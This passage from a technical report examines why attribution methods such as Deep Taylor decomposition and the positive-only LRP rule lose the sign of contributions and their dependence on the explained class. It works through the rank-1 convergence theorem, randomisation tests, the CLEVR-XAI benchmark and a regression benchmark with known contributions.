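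Webel and colleagues drew their results as maps of each molecule, using a technique by Riniker and Landrum that weights each atom by how removing it changes the prediction. Those weights can be negative. Webel and colleagues used relevance from the positive-only rule instead, and they note that the resulting weights can only be positive, with darker green meaning more relevance. A group of atoms that lowered the predicted toxicity can therefore be blank or green, so the map cannot identify protective groups. Averaging over many molecules does not help, because there are no negative values to offset the positive ones. Webel and colleagues favoured Deep Taylor decomposition over Integrated Gradients partly because it needs one backward pass instead of about a thousand steps, but the z-rule also needs only one pass and keeps the sign.

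Bit 85, one of their five bits, shows why this matters to a chemist. It occurred in 63 of the molecules that they could explain, but only 39 of these (62%) were toxic in the laboratory, compared with between 88.5% and 96.2% for the other four bits. This is partly because several arrangements of atoms share bit 85. But even the most common arrangement, part of a ring structure found in 52 of the 63 molecules, was present in nearly as many harmless molecules as toxic ones. Webel and colleagues suggest that the toxicity of these compounds depends on the groups attached to the ring structure.

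The network partly distinguished toxic from harmless molecules with this structure. In the test set, it gave the toxic ones an average probability of 0.77 and the harmless ones 0.64. The harmless molecules may lack a group that raises the score, or they may contain one that lowers it. To make a toxic compound safer, a chemist would remove a group in the first case and add one in the second, but can't tell which to do from a map with only one sign.

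## Whether Taylor's theorem supports these explanations

Taylor's theorem does not remove the sign by itself. For the single neuron $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$, three root points led to three different rules. All three expansions were exact, including the one that gave $x_2$ a negative message. Montavon and colleagues chose among them using a requirement that is not part of the theorem. With several layers, the expansions may not even remain valid. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined this problem in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* because other researchers had cited the Taylor derivation as a reason to trust LRP.

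### Where a root point may lie

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region of the input space. If the input $x$ and the root point $\tilde{x}$ lie in the same region, the first-order Taylor expansion is exact. If they lie in different regions, Taylor's theorem does not apply and gives no bound on the error, because it requires continuous derivatives on a convex set that contains both points.

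The function $f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 2)$ has output 4 and slope 2 at $x = 3$. Its nearest root is $x = 0$, but the slope between 0 and 2 is only 1. Expanding from 0 gives 3 with slope 1 and 6 with slope 2, instead of the actual output of 4. The linear region around $x = 3$ contains no root, because every output there is above 2. Needing a root in the same region as the input is a serious restriction in deep networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, which leaves very little room around each input.

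Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding one layer at a time doesn't enlarge the region permitted for root points. At the top, the relevance is the output itself. One layer down, the relevance is built from the derivatives of the relevance above, so it can be linear only where the network from that layer to the output is linear. A root point for any layer must therefore lie in the same linear region of this remaining network as the actual activations. The propagation rules don't enforce this, because each one computes its root points from the weights of a single neuron.

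Montavon and colleagues required non-positive biases so that the origin would be a root. Sixt and Landgraf object that a neuron with a bias of $-1$ is inactive at the origin, where both its output and its gradient are zero. The origin then lies in a different region from any input with a positive output.

### If the root points are fixed

Suppose all root points are valid and do not move when the input changes slightly. Write $a_i$ for the activations of a layer and $R_j$ for the relevances in the layer above, as functions of those activations. Each layer's relevance is then

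$$R_i(a) = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\,\bigl(a_i - \tilde{a}_i^{(j)}\bigr).$$

The derivatives are constant within a linear region, and so are the root points. Differentiating the layer's total relevance therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i} \sum_{i'} R_{i'} = \frac{\partial}{\partial a_i} \sum_j R_j.$$

The total relevance has the same slope in both layers. At the output the total is $f$, so the slope is the derivative of $f$ at every layer below. With a single root point $\tilde{x}$ for the input layer, the result is

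$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

plus any relevance left at the root point itself. This has the form of input×gradient, and with $\tilde{x} = 0$ it is input×gradient. Sixt and Landgraf point out that Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to find something more stable than the gradient.

The formula can return both signs, but the sign it gives a feature still depends on the root point. The earlier network, $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$ with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, has gradient $(2, -1)$ at $x = (2, 1)$. Because the network has no biases, the line from the input towards the origin stays inside one linear region, so the origin is a valid root point as a limit. Using the origin gives the attributions $(+4, -1)$. But the point $(1, 2)$ is also a root in the same region, and using it gives $(+2, +1)$.

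The positive-only rule produced these same numbers for this network. They are correct relative to $(1, 2)$, because lowering $x_2$ from 2 to 1 raises the output, but wrong relative to zero, the baseline a reader would normally assume. Applying the rule doesn't involve searching for $(1, 2)$, so nobody looking at the map would know that this point has to be the baseline.

More generally, one can justify attributions $R_i$ that sum to $f(x)$ by setting $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - R_i / (\partial f / \partial x_i)$, provided that the slopes are not zero and the resulting point stays in the linear region.

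### If the root points move with the input

In practice the root points do move. For the neuron $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$, the positive-only rule shrinks $x_1$ until the neuron switches off, which puts the root point at $(x_2/2,\, x_2)$. The derivative of the distance to a moving root point contains an additional term, which for one activation is

$$\frac{d}{da}\bigl(a - \tilde{a}(a)\bigr) = 1 - \frac{d\tilde{a}}{da}.$$

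This factor multiplies the relevance that reaches the layer below. The theorem restricts where a root point may lie, but not how fast it moves. If the root point moves three times as fast as the activation, the factor is $-2$ and the relevance below changes sign. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of moving root points can justify any explanation, and that a theory with this much freedom is insufficient. They contrast it with Shapley values, which are uniquely determined by four axioms.

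Their argument undermines the justification for a rule without showing that the rule's maps are wrong. Nobody tunes how root points move to get a desired map. The training-free version of Deep Taylor decomposition ignores that movement, but ignoring it is one of the ways attributions lose their sign.

With the moving root point, the relevance of $x_1$ is $2(x_1 - x_2/2) = 2x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are themselves hidden neurons, an exact expansion in the next layer down would still show that $x_2$ lowers this relevance. The training-free version instead uses the form $c\,x_1$ and treats $c$ as a constant, which removes the influence of $x_2$. But $c$ is actually $2 - x_2/x_1$, which is 1.5 at $(2, 1)$ and 1 at $(1, 1)$. Sixt and Landgraf allow that $c$ could be constant within a linear region, but here it varies even within one.

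So two choices remove the sign of the attributions in a deep network, and Taylor's theorem requires neither. The first is to use a root point that leaves the inhibiting inputs unchanged. The second is to treat a factor as constant although it depends on those inputs.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the linear regions but bring back the higher-order terms. Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer's expansion then adds another order of derivatives, so a network with $n$ layers involves derivatives of order $n$, whose behavior is unclear.

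### How often the root points are invalid

Sixt and Landgraf tested how often root points fall outside the permitted region on an untrained network with ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons each. Its weights were random and its biases were non-positive. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and explicitly computed the root points for the z-rule, the γ-rule with $\gamma = 1$, the w²-rule and the positive-only rule. Then they compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input.

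If a root point is in the same linear region as the original input, the gradients at the two points must be equal. Every root point should meet this condition, but some failed under each of the four rules. For one rule, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, so at least 61.30% were outside the valid region. The true share outside it may be higher, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. Under the same rule, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the input, so moving to them explains nothing about the output.

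Sixt and Landgraf wanted only a counterexample, and an untrained network with ten inputs is enough for that, but it provides little evidence about how common the problem is in real classifiers. They expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks because those have more regions, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### Where the negative contributions go

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, use Taylor's theorem differently, by expanding the function to higher orders around a fixed baseline. The difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline becomes a sum of terms, some involving one feature and others several. In a correct assignment, a feature receives all the terms that involve it alone, a share of the interactions it takes part in, and nothing from terms that do not involve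 it.

Applied to one layer, Deep Taylor decomposition fails this test. Deng and colleagues show that an exciting input $i$ receives its proper share plus

$$\frac{z_i^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'}^+}\, T_-,$$

where $T_-$ is the sum of all terms that involve an inhibiting input. The rule therefore moves the negative contributions to the positive features, where they reduce the scores. In $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2, 1)$, the contributions relative to zero are 4 and $-1$, and the rule gives $x_1$ the sum, 3.

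The αβ-rule has a similar flaw, because α and β fix each group's share of the neuron's output, whatever the group contributed.

DeepLIFT RevealCancel, a variant of DeepLIFT, also separates the two groups, but it measures each group's effect on the output by averaging the effect of adding it first and the effect of adding it second, as Shapley values do. In the example, adding the positive group first raises the output from 0 to 4. When it is added second, the output starts at 0, because the ReLU cuts off the $-1$, and rises to 3. The average effect is 3.5. Adding the negative group first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the output from 4 to 3, so its average effect is $-0.5$.

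| Rule, for one neuron with output 3 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 4 | −1 |
| positive-only rule (Deep Taylor) | 3 | 0 |
| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 6 | −3 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Deng and colleagues call Deep Taylor decomposition and the αβ-rule improper for attribution. Their criticism is about the baseline and doesn't contradict Montavon and colleagues' derivation, in which $x_2$ gets zero because it has the same value at the root point as at the input.

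Not every signed rule satisfies the framework. Deng and colleagues set three principles: a small approximation error, a correct assignment and an unbiased baseline. Input×gradient and the ε-rule meet none of them, because they ignore interactions between features. Deep Taylor decomposition meets the first, and RevealCancel meets the first two. The analysis also needs a differentiable network, so Deng and colleagues replace the ReLU with softplus, and their conclusions may not all carry over to ReLU networks.

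### Deriving the rules from optimal transport

A different foundation might still favour the positive-only rule. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, derive the LRP rules without a Taylor expansion. They treat relevance as a flow that runs backwards through the network and is conserved at every hidden neuron. Each connection also has a reference value $\rho_{ij}$, taken from the forward pass. Among all the flows that conserve relevance, they look for the one whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of the reference, as measured by relative entropy. The unique solution is

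$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\rho_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \rho_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

This is the z-rule if the reference is the signed contributions $z_{ij}$, and the positive-only rule if the reference is only their positive parts. A non-negative reference always gives relevances with the same sign as the output, while a signed reference can give both positive and negative relevances.

Taylor's theorem doesn't determine which reference to use, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that it doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. The smallest relative entropy is always zero, so the solution has exactly the same proportions as the reference, and the sign is fixed before the optimisation starts.

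A mathematical advantage of non-negative references is that they allow the positive-only rule to be interpreted as a random walk. Researchers can then ask which hidden units carry the relevance of a particular part of an image. Signed references require an extended definition of relative entropy and do not allow this interpretation.

### Noise and the case for non-negative relevance

The defenders of Deep Taylor decomposition had practical reasons for not expanding the network directly. Roots are hard to find, and Sixt and Landgraf report two other reasons. A tiny change to an image can alter the output greatly, so the nearest root may differ from the image only by a meaningless pattern. In deep networks, the gradient is also noisy even where the output is accurate. Conserved, non-negative relevance should give a steadier map, because large positive and negative values cannot cancel.

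The concern about noise is well founded. Consider $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ near $(1, 2)$, where contributions of $+2$ and $-2$ cancel. If the neuron is just below its threshold, both inputs get zero. Just above it, the neuron's value is almost zero, but the z-rule gives the inputs about $+2$ and $-2$. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the z-rule jumps in this way when an isolated ReLU switches, whereas the positive-only rule changes continuously. (Every rule can jump when a different input wins in a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest of several values.)

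They also compared the rules on VGG-16, an image classifier. One was an αβ-rule they had modified to conserve relevance even at neurons with no negative contributions.

| Measurement on VGG-16 | z-rule | positive-only rule | modified αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative share of the pixel relevance | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Share of the output assigned to biases | 92% | 16% | 32% |
| Change in the map after tiny noise (median) | 1.5% | 0.06% | 0.073% |
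| Faithfulness score (higher is better) | 0.053 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The faithfulness score compares how the class score falls when patches are blurred in increasing versus decreasing order of relevance. A random map scored $-0.001$, so the z-rule did little better than chance. This is strong evidence against using the plain z-rule on every layer of VGG-16, but it does not support removing negative relevance, because the modified αβ-rule kept some negative relevance and was about as stable and faithful as the positive-only rule.

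The ranking also depends on the network. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden values can be negative, the positive-only rule lost a median of 45% of the output because some neurons had no inputs with positive contributions to receive it. A version modified to conserve relevance scored 0.216 for faithfulness, the same as the z-rule.

Stable maps can also be insensitive to the class being explained. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri compared the maps for the two highest-ranked classes by the absolute value of each pixel's relevance. The rank correlation was 0.76 for the z-rule and 1.00 for the other two rules in the table, which means those two ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. This was true even of the αβ-rule, which includes negative relevance.

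## Experiments that randomise the network or change the explained class

An explanation of the score for "cat" should differ from an explanation of the score for "dog", because the network computes the two scores with different weights. Gibaru and Nyiri found near-identical pixel rankings for two classes on VGG-16, which suggests that some LRP rules fail this test. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test, which replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down. If the map stays the same after some layers are randomised, it cannot depend on what those layers had learned. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed this randomisation test.

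Sixt and colleagues ran both tests on LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods, and most of them failed. In one example, they used the positive-only rule to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them added up to 0.000371. They traced the failure to the lack of negative numbers in the propagation rule.

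### How the class disappears on the way down

In a layer with two neurons and two inputs, a rule that conserves relevance passes a share $a$ of neuron 1's relevance to input 1 and the rest to input 2. It passes a share $b$ of neuron 2's relevance to input 1 and the rest to input 2. If one class puts a unit of relevance on neuron 1 and another class puts it on neuron 2, input 1 receives $a$ for the first class and $b$ for the second, so the two explanations differ by $a - b$ at that input. Each further layer with the same shares multiplies this difference by $a - b$.

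Under the positive-only rule, the shares lie between 0 and 1, so the difference cannot grow. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.4$, it is 0.3 after one layer and about 0.002 after five. It keeps its size only if one share is 1 and the other is 0, which means the two neurons have no input in common. Under the z-rule, shares can be negative or greater than 1. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the difference doubles at every layer. The class therefore stays visible in the map, but the growing values help explain why the z-rule's maps look noisy.

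Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their product of matrices, each column of a layer's matrix contains the shares that one neuron passes down. Their theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of bounded size, none of which has a column of zeros. The sequence must converge to a limit, and the limit must have no zero column and no two columns at right angles to each other. Under these conditions, the product tends to a matrix of rank 1:

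$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^{T}.$$

Every column of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same vector, here $c$. Applying the matrix to any starting relevance $v$ gives

$$c\,\gamma^{T} v = (\gamma^{T} v)\, c,$$

and $\gamma^{T} v$ is a single number. The layers near the output, which decide the class, can therefore change only the scale of the map and its overall sign. Most software rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the scale as well.

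Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix in the proof are arrows with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a sum of the old arrows with non-negative weights. The new arrows all lie inside the old cone, so the cone narrows with each multiplication until only one direction is left. Sixt and colleagues track the cosine of the widest angle between the columns. It never decreases and cannot exceed 1, so it converges, and they show that its limit can be below 1 only in the excluded cases. The argument would fail with negative weights because a new arrow could then point outside the cone.

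Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't establish how close they get to convergence. Sixt and colleagues simulated a chain of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The columns approached a single direction exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their directions were numerically indistinguishable. Dense layers satisfy the theorem's conditions, but convolutional layers mix information more slowly because each neuron covers only a small patch. If the patch is a single location, relevance doesn't move between locations, and convergence happens separately at each one.

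### Convergence in trained networks

Comparing finished maps doesn't reveal where in the network the information disappears. Sixt and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They kept the network and the image unchanged, replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random numbers, and passed these numbers down with the rule they were testing. Then they did the same with other random numbers and compared the two results, $r$ and $r'$, at each lower layer:

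$$s = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r \rVert\, \lVert r' \rVert}.$$

A similarity of 1, ignoring overall sign, means that both starting points led to the same pattern. In convolutional layers, the similarity was calculated separately at each location.

The experiments used three networks. A small network with four convolutional and two dense layers was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny images in ten classes. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were trained on the photographs of ImageNet. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which copy activations past some of the layers. All results come from 200 validation images, with five random vectors for each image.

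The comparison included PatternAttribution as well as the LRP rules. PatternAttribution uses the data to estimate which direction of a neuron's input carries signal rather than noise, and multiplies the weights by that direction. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge.

| Method | Convergence towards a single pattern |
|---|---|
| positive-only rule | very fast; median similarity above 0.999999 even on the small network |
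| αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) | yes |
| αβ-rule (α = 5, β = 4) | weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | slower, but still exponential |
| composite LRP | on VGG-16 only within the convolutional layers; on ResNet-50 across the image |
| z-rule | no |
| DeepLIFT | no |

The tests on finished maps divided the methods into the same two groups. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. When they randomised the weights of VGG-16, the converging methods still produced similar maps after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

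The result for $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ is the least expected, since this rule does produce negative relevance, but a few negative entries are not enough to keep the class visible. At a neuron with both positive and negative contributions, the rule multiplies the incoming relevance by 2 for the positive group and by $-1$ for the negative group. Only a third of the relevance it passes on, measured in absolute terms, has its sign reversed, so the positive part dominates. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, the proportion rises to four ninths, which slowed the convergence on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier.

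Composite LRP did better on VGG-16, where its maps changed when the weights changed. The z-rule in the dense layers preserves the differences between classes, and convergence starts only where the αβ-rule takes over. Sixt and colleagues observed that the dense layers could make whole areas of the map stronger or weaker, but could not bring out different details within an area. Sixt and Landgraf describe this as a fixed picture that the upper layers can rescale on a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8 cells. Such a grid can be enough to tell separate objects apart, and composite LRP does well on the synthetic images described later in this report. It is less suited to ResNet-50, which averages over all locations before its only dense layer, so every location receives the same gradient. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few overlapping patches soon cover the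 whole image.

Many users never noticed the problem. Sixt and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs show a single object, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. They also say the failure may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, local detail is informative, and the whole brain is affected, so there is little conflicting evidence.

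### Why DeepLIFT keeps the class

DeepLIFT uses the whole difference between the input and a reference, such as an all-zero or blurred image, whereas the gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change. It calculates a multiplier for each input, the change in the output per unit of change in that input. An input's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference, and the attributions add up to the difference in the output. For a ReLU, the simpler of DeepLIFT's two rules divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its total input.

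DeepLIFT differs from the positive-only rule in how it treats the weights between layers. It keeps two multipliers for each neuron $j$: $m_j^{+}$ for changes that push the neuron up, and $m_j^{-}$ for changes that push it down. An input above its reference value pushes a neuron up through a positive weight and down through a negative one. Its own multiplier is therefore

$$m_i = \sum_j \bigl( w_{ij}^{+}\, m_j^{+} + w_{ij}^{-}\, m_j^{-} \bigr).$$

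For example, the network from the beginning of this report has the output $h_1 - h_2$, with $h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, -x_1 + 3x_2)$. With a reference of zero and the input $(2, 1)$, both multipliers of $h_1$ are 1 and both multipliers of $h_2$ are $-1$. The multiplier of $x_1$ is $2 \cdot 1 + (-1)(-1) = 3$, so its attribution is $+6$. The term $(-1)(-1)$ is positive because $x_1$ suppresses $h_2$, and $h_2$ lowers the output. The multiplier of $x_2$ is $3 \cdot (-1) + (-1) \cdot 1 = -4$, so its attribution is $-4$.

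Sixt and colleagues suspected that this mixing of positive and negative relevance prevents the convergence, so they built a version of DeepLIFT without it. Their version uses only the positive weights in the rule for inputs above the reference and only the negative weights in the rule for inputs below it, so the two calculations run separately. The first converges because it multiplies non-negative matrices, and the second also converges because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. In the experiments, this version was among the fastest to converge, although numerical problems made the measurement unreliable in the first layers of ResNet-50. Because nothing else in the method had changed, this is good evidence that the mixing keeps DeepLIFT's attributions dependent on the explained class.

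### Losing the class and losing the sign

The positive-only rule can lose both the sign of attributions and their dependence on the explained class. Both failures come from matrices without negative entries, but a method can have one without the other. Take a linear model with two outputs, $f_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $f_2 = -x_1 + 3x_2$. At $x = (2, 1)$, the outputs are 3 and 1, and the positive-only rule gives the attributions $(3, 0)$ for $f_1$ and $(0, 1)$ for $f_2$. The two maps assign relevance to different features, but neither shows that the other feature lowered the output. The rule loses the sign here in a single layer, but it usually takes several layers for the attributions to stop depending on the class.

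The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ returns negative relevance, but the pattern hardly changes with the class. A negative pixel can't be specific evidence against "cat" if it would also be negative in the maps for "dog" and "teapot". Users may therefore read more into such a map than into one without negative values.

The tests do not check whether the signs are correct. A method that reversed every sign in a perfect map would pass both, because its maps would still change with the class and with the weights. Only a task where each feature's true contribution is known can reveal this error.

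### Contrastive LRP

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, reported that LRP maps look the same for every class, two years before the rank-1 theorem. They used the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule in the first layer and the positive-only rule above it. For each photograph, they explained the three highest-ranked classes and then ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred, and the maps were almost identical.

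Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity between explanations of different classes to the pattern of active neurons. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero receives no relevance, and a max-pooling layer sends relevance only to its largest input. The image determines which neurons are active and which inputs are largest, so the same neurons receive relevance whichever class is explained. The researchers expected this to affect gradients too.

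Sixt and colleagues reject this account. The z-rule depends on the same ReLUs and pooling, but its relevance did not converge. The set of active neurons limits where relevance can go but does not determine how much each neuron gets. Under the z-rule, these amounts differ between classes. The positive-only rule removes these differences by averaging over many paths.

To bring the class back, Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for the opposite concept. If $R$ explains "zebra", then $R_{\text{dual}}$ explains "not zebra", and the result is

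$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\, R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

Gu and colleagues built the opposite concept in two ways. One spreads the zebra score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there. The other reverses the signs of the weights that lead to the zebra output. They reported better results than with LRP in an ablation study and in a pointing game, which checks whether the most relevant pixel lies on the right object.

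Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction in contrastive LRP does not prevent the maps from converging. If two maps have the same total and the same pattern, their difference is zero everywhere. Contrastive LRP therefore shows only the part that has not yet converged, which may be a tiny fraction of the relevance in a deep network. The same criticism applies to contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, which adds negative entries only to the last layer's matrix. With additional dense layers below that layer, the maps would again become the same for every class.

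Contrastive LRP can recover the signs of contributions before its formula sets negative values to zero. In the earlier network $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$, with $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2)$, the true contributions at the input $(2, 1)$ are $+4$ and $-1$. The positive-only rule gives the relevance map $(2, 1)$. With the signs of the last layer's weights reversed, only $h_2$ contributes positively, so the dual map is $(0, 3)$. The difference between the maps is $(2, -2)$, which has the right signs, but the maximum in the formula then changes the $-2$ to zero.

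Leaving out the maximum would help only where the subtraction happens in the last layer. If a hidden neuron computes $2h_1 - 3h_2$ and the output copies it, reversing the sign of the last weight leaves no positive contribution to propagate, so the dual map is empty and $x_2$ keeps its incorrect positive score.

### Questions about coloured shapes

A map that ignores the class should perform badly when an image contains several objects and only one matters. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020; journal version 2022) introduced such a task. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about 10,000 computer-generated images, each showing three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. The program that generates each question also identifies the objects needed to answer it, and a good map should place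 most of its relevance on them. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones.

Arras and colleagues measured the share of relevance that falls on the target objects, and the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on them. These measures require maps without negative values, so they first converted every map, for example by dropping the negative numbers. They tried ten conversions and reported the best one for each method. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method finds the right object, but not whether it assigns the correct sign.

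The positive-only rule did particularly well, which seems to contradict the rank-1 theorem. In the journal version, Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers. They also argued that ordinary image classifiers should be expected to give similar maps for different classes, because these networks detect every important feature of the image, whatever the class, and combine the features into class scores only in the last layer.

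Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment to find out why the rule had succeeded. They trained a network of the same design, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original. They compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". They also made maps for the correct answer to a different question about the same image. The relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but the maps showed no visible difference when they changed only the answer.

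The design of the network explains both results. Its convolutional layers reduce the image to an 8 by 8 grid of locations. The network then forms all pairs of these locations and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair before processing them further. The question therefore affects which neurons are active in the layers just above the grid, and the positive-only rule reflects these activations. The answer, however, depends on the last layers, whose influence has disappeared by the time the relevance reaches the pixels.

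So the rule highlighted the object that the question was about, but it didn't explain the answer. Sixt and Landgraf warn that if someone altered the network to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would stay the same. Their result also weakens the suggestion that only extremely deep networks are at risk, because the answer had no visible effect on the map in the network that the benchmark uses.

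### Objections to the randomisation test

Several of LRP's inventors have questioned whether the randomisation test compares methods fairly. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that its results disagree with those of tests that blur the parts of an image a method rates most relevant and record how far the network's score falls. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better in the blurring tests than the gradient, input×gradient and Integrated Gradients, although the randomisation test had favoured the gradient methods.

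One reason is the way the test measures similarity. The structural similarity index multiplies two factors for each pair of corresponding patches in the two maps. One factor compares the patches' average values. The other compares their patterns, and for patches $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a constant. If the two patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the index is very small. The test counts a small index as a success, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent score. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate a method's response to the weights from the noise in its maps. This weakens the case for the z-rule, whose low similarity scores may partly reflect its noise.

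Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct explanation should survive the test to some extent. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever happens above them. Large activations also tend to remain important. If a neuron receives two groups of inputs of equal size, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other, their formula gives a probability of about 6% that the weaker group contributes more under random weights. They applied composite LRP to VGG-16 before and after randomising its upper layers. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stood out both times, while the surface of a lake remained blank.

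Skip connections preserve even more when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, which is smaller than ResNet-50, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. The map also barely changed, because most of the relevance had gone through the skip connection. A completely different map would have been wrong, since the network had changed so little.

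Discarding the signs makes the problem worse, because an attribution can turn from positive to negative when the weights change, and a test on absolute values misses this. Integrated Gradients appeared to fail the original test, which used absolute values, but Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that the method passed once they kept the signs.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to check for any response, not to rank the methods that pass. Used this way, the test still counts against applying the positive-only rule in every layer of VGG-16, because the maps stayed nearly the same after randomisation. Binder and colleagues' arguments explain why two maps may resemble each other, but not why the maps for two unrelated classes should be almost identical. The cosine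 measure also avoids their main objections, because it leaves the network intact and doesn't use the structural similarity index.

### Maps that resemble the input

The rank-1 theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because its backward pass applies a ReLU and so isn't a simple product of matrices. Its maps still look much like those of the positive-only rule. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a single explanation for both in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They define a map's alignment as its cosine similarity with the input image, and argue that discarding negative terms in the backward pass increases it.

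Zheng and colleagues start with one hidden layer of many neurons with random weights. A neuron is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. When the weight vectors of the active neurons are added up, the parts perpendicular to the input cancel, leaving a vector that points towards the input. The plain gradient lacks this alignment because it also subtracts the weight vectors of neurons with negative relevance. They prove that the map approaches the input, up to scale, if the weights have no preferred direction. A further theorem, which assumes orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, shows that alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below. On this account, maps change little when the weights are randomised because random weights produce the alignment just as well as trained ones.

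Zheng and colleagues therefore read the maps as pictures of the information that the network used, rather than as scores for each pixel. They treat negative values as part of that information, not as evidence against the class, so the sign has no separate meaning. This reading fits their observation that maps from an untrained VGG-16 are closer to the original image, while maps from a trained one lose the background and keep the edges of the object.

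They tested their account against the rank-1 theorem by deleting weights instead of randomising them. In a dense layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons, and the maps lost much of their content. They interpret the theorem as predicting no change at all, but deleting nearly all the weights produces columns of zeros and neurons that share no inputs, and the theorem excludes both cases.

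Zheng and colleagues also tested Binder and colleagues' point about large activations by starting the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of its positive activations. When they started in a high layer of VGG-16, both versions gave practically the same map, so the map does not depend on the large activations in that layer. The rank-1 theorem also predicts that different starting points lead to the same pattern under the positive-only rule. The experiment is therefore evidence against large activations as the main cause, but it does not distinguish between alignment and convergence.

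## A climate-like regression benchmark with known contributions

Randomisation tests don't check signs, so researchers also need tasks whose contributions are known in advance. Mamalakis and colleagues, whose climate network supplied earlier examples of sign failure, published such a task in June 2022. Both its outputs and its contributions can be positive or negative.

### A function with a known answer

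The benchmark uses an additively separable function, which means that each feature has its own local function and the output is their sum:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_d(x_d), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

Setting feature $i$ to zero removes only $C_i(x_i)$ from the sum, so the feature's true contribution relative to a zero baseline is $C_i(x_i)$, however complicated the local function is.

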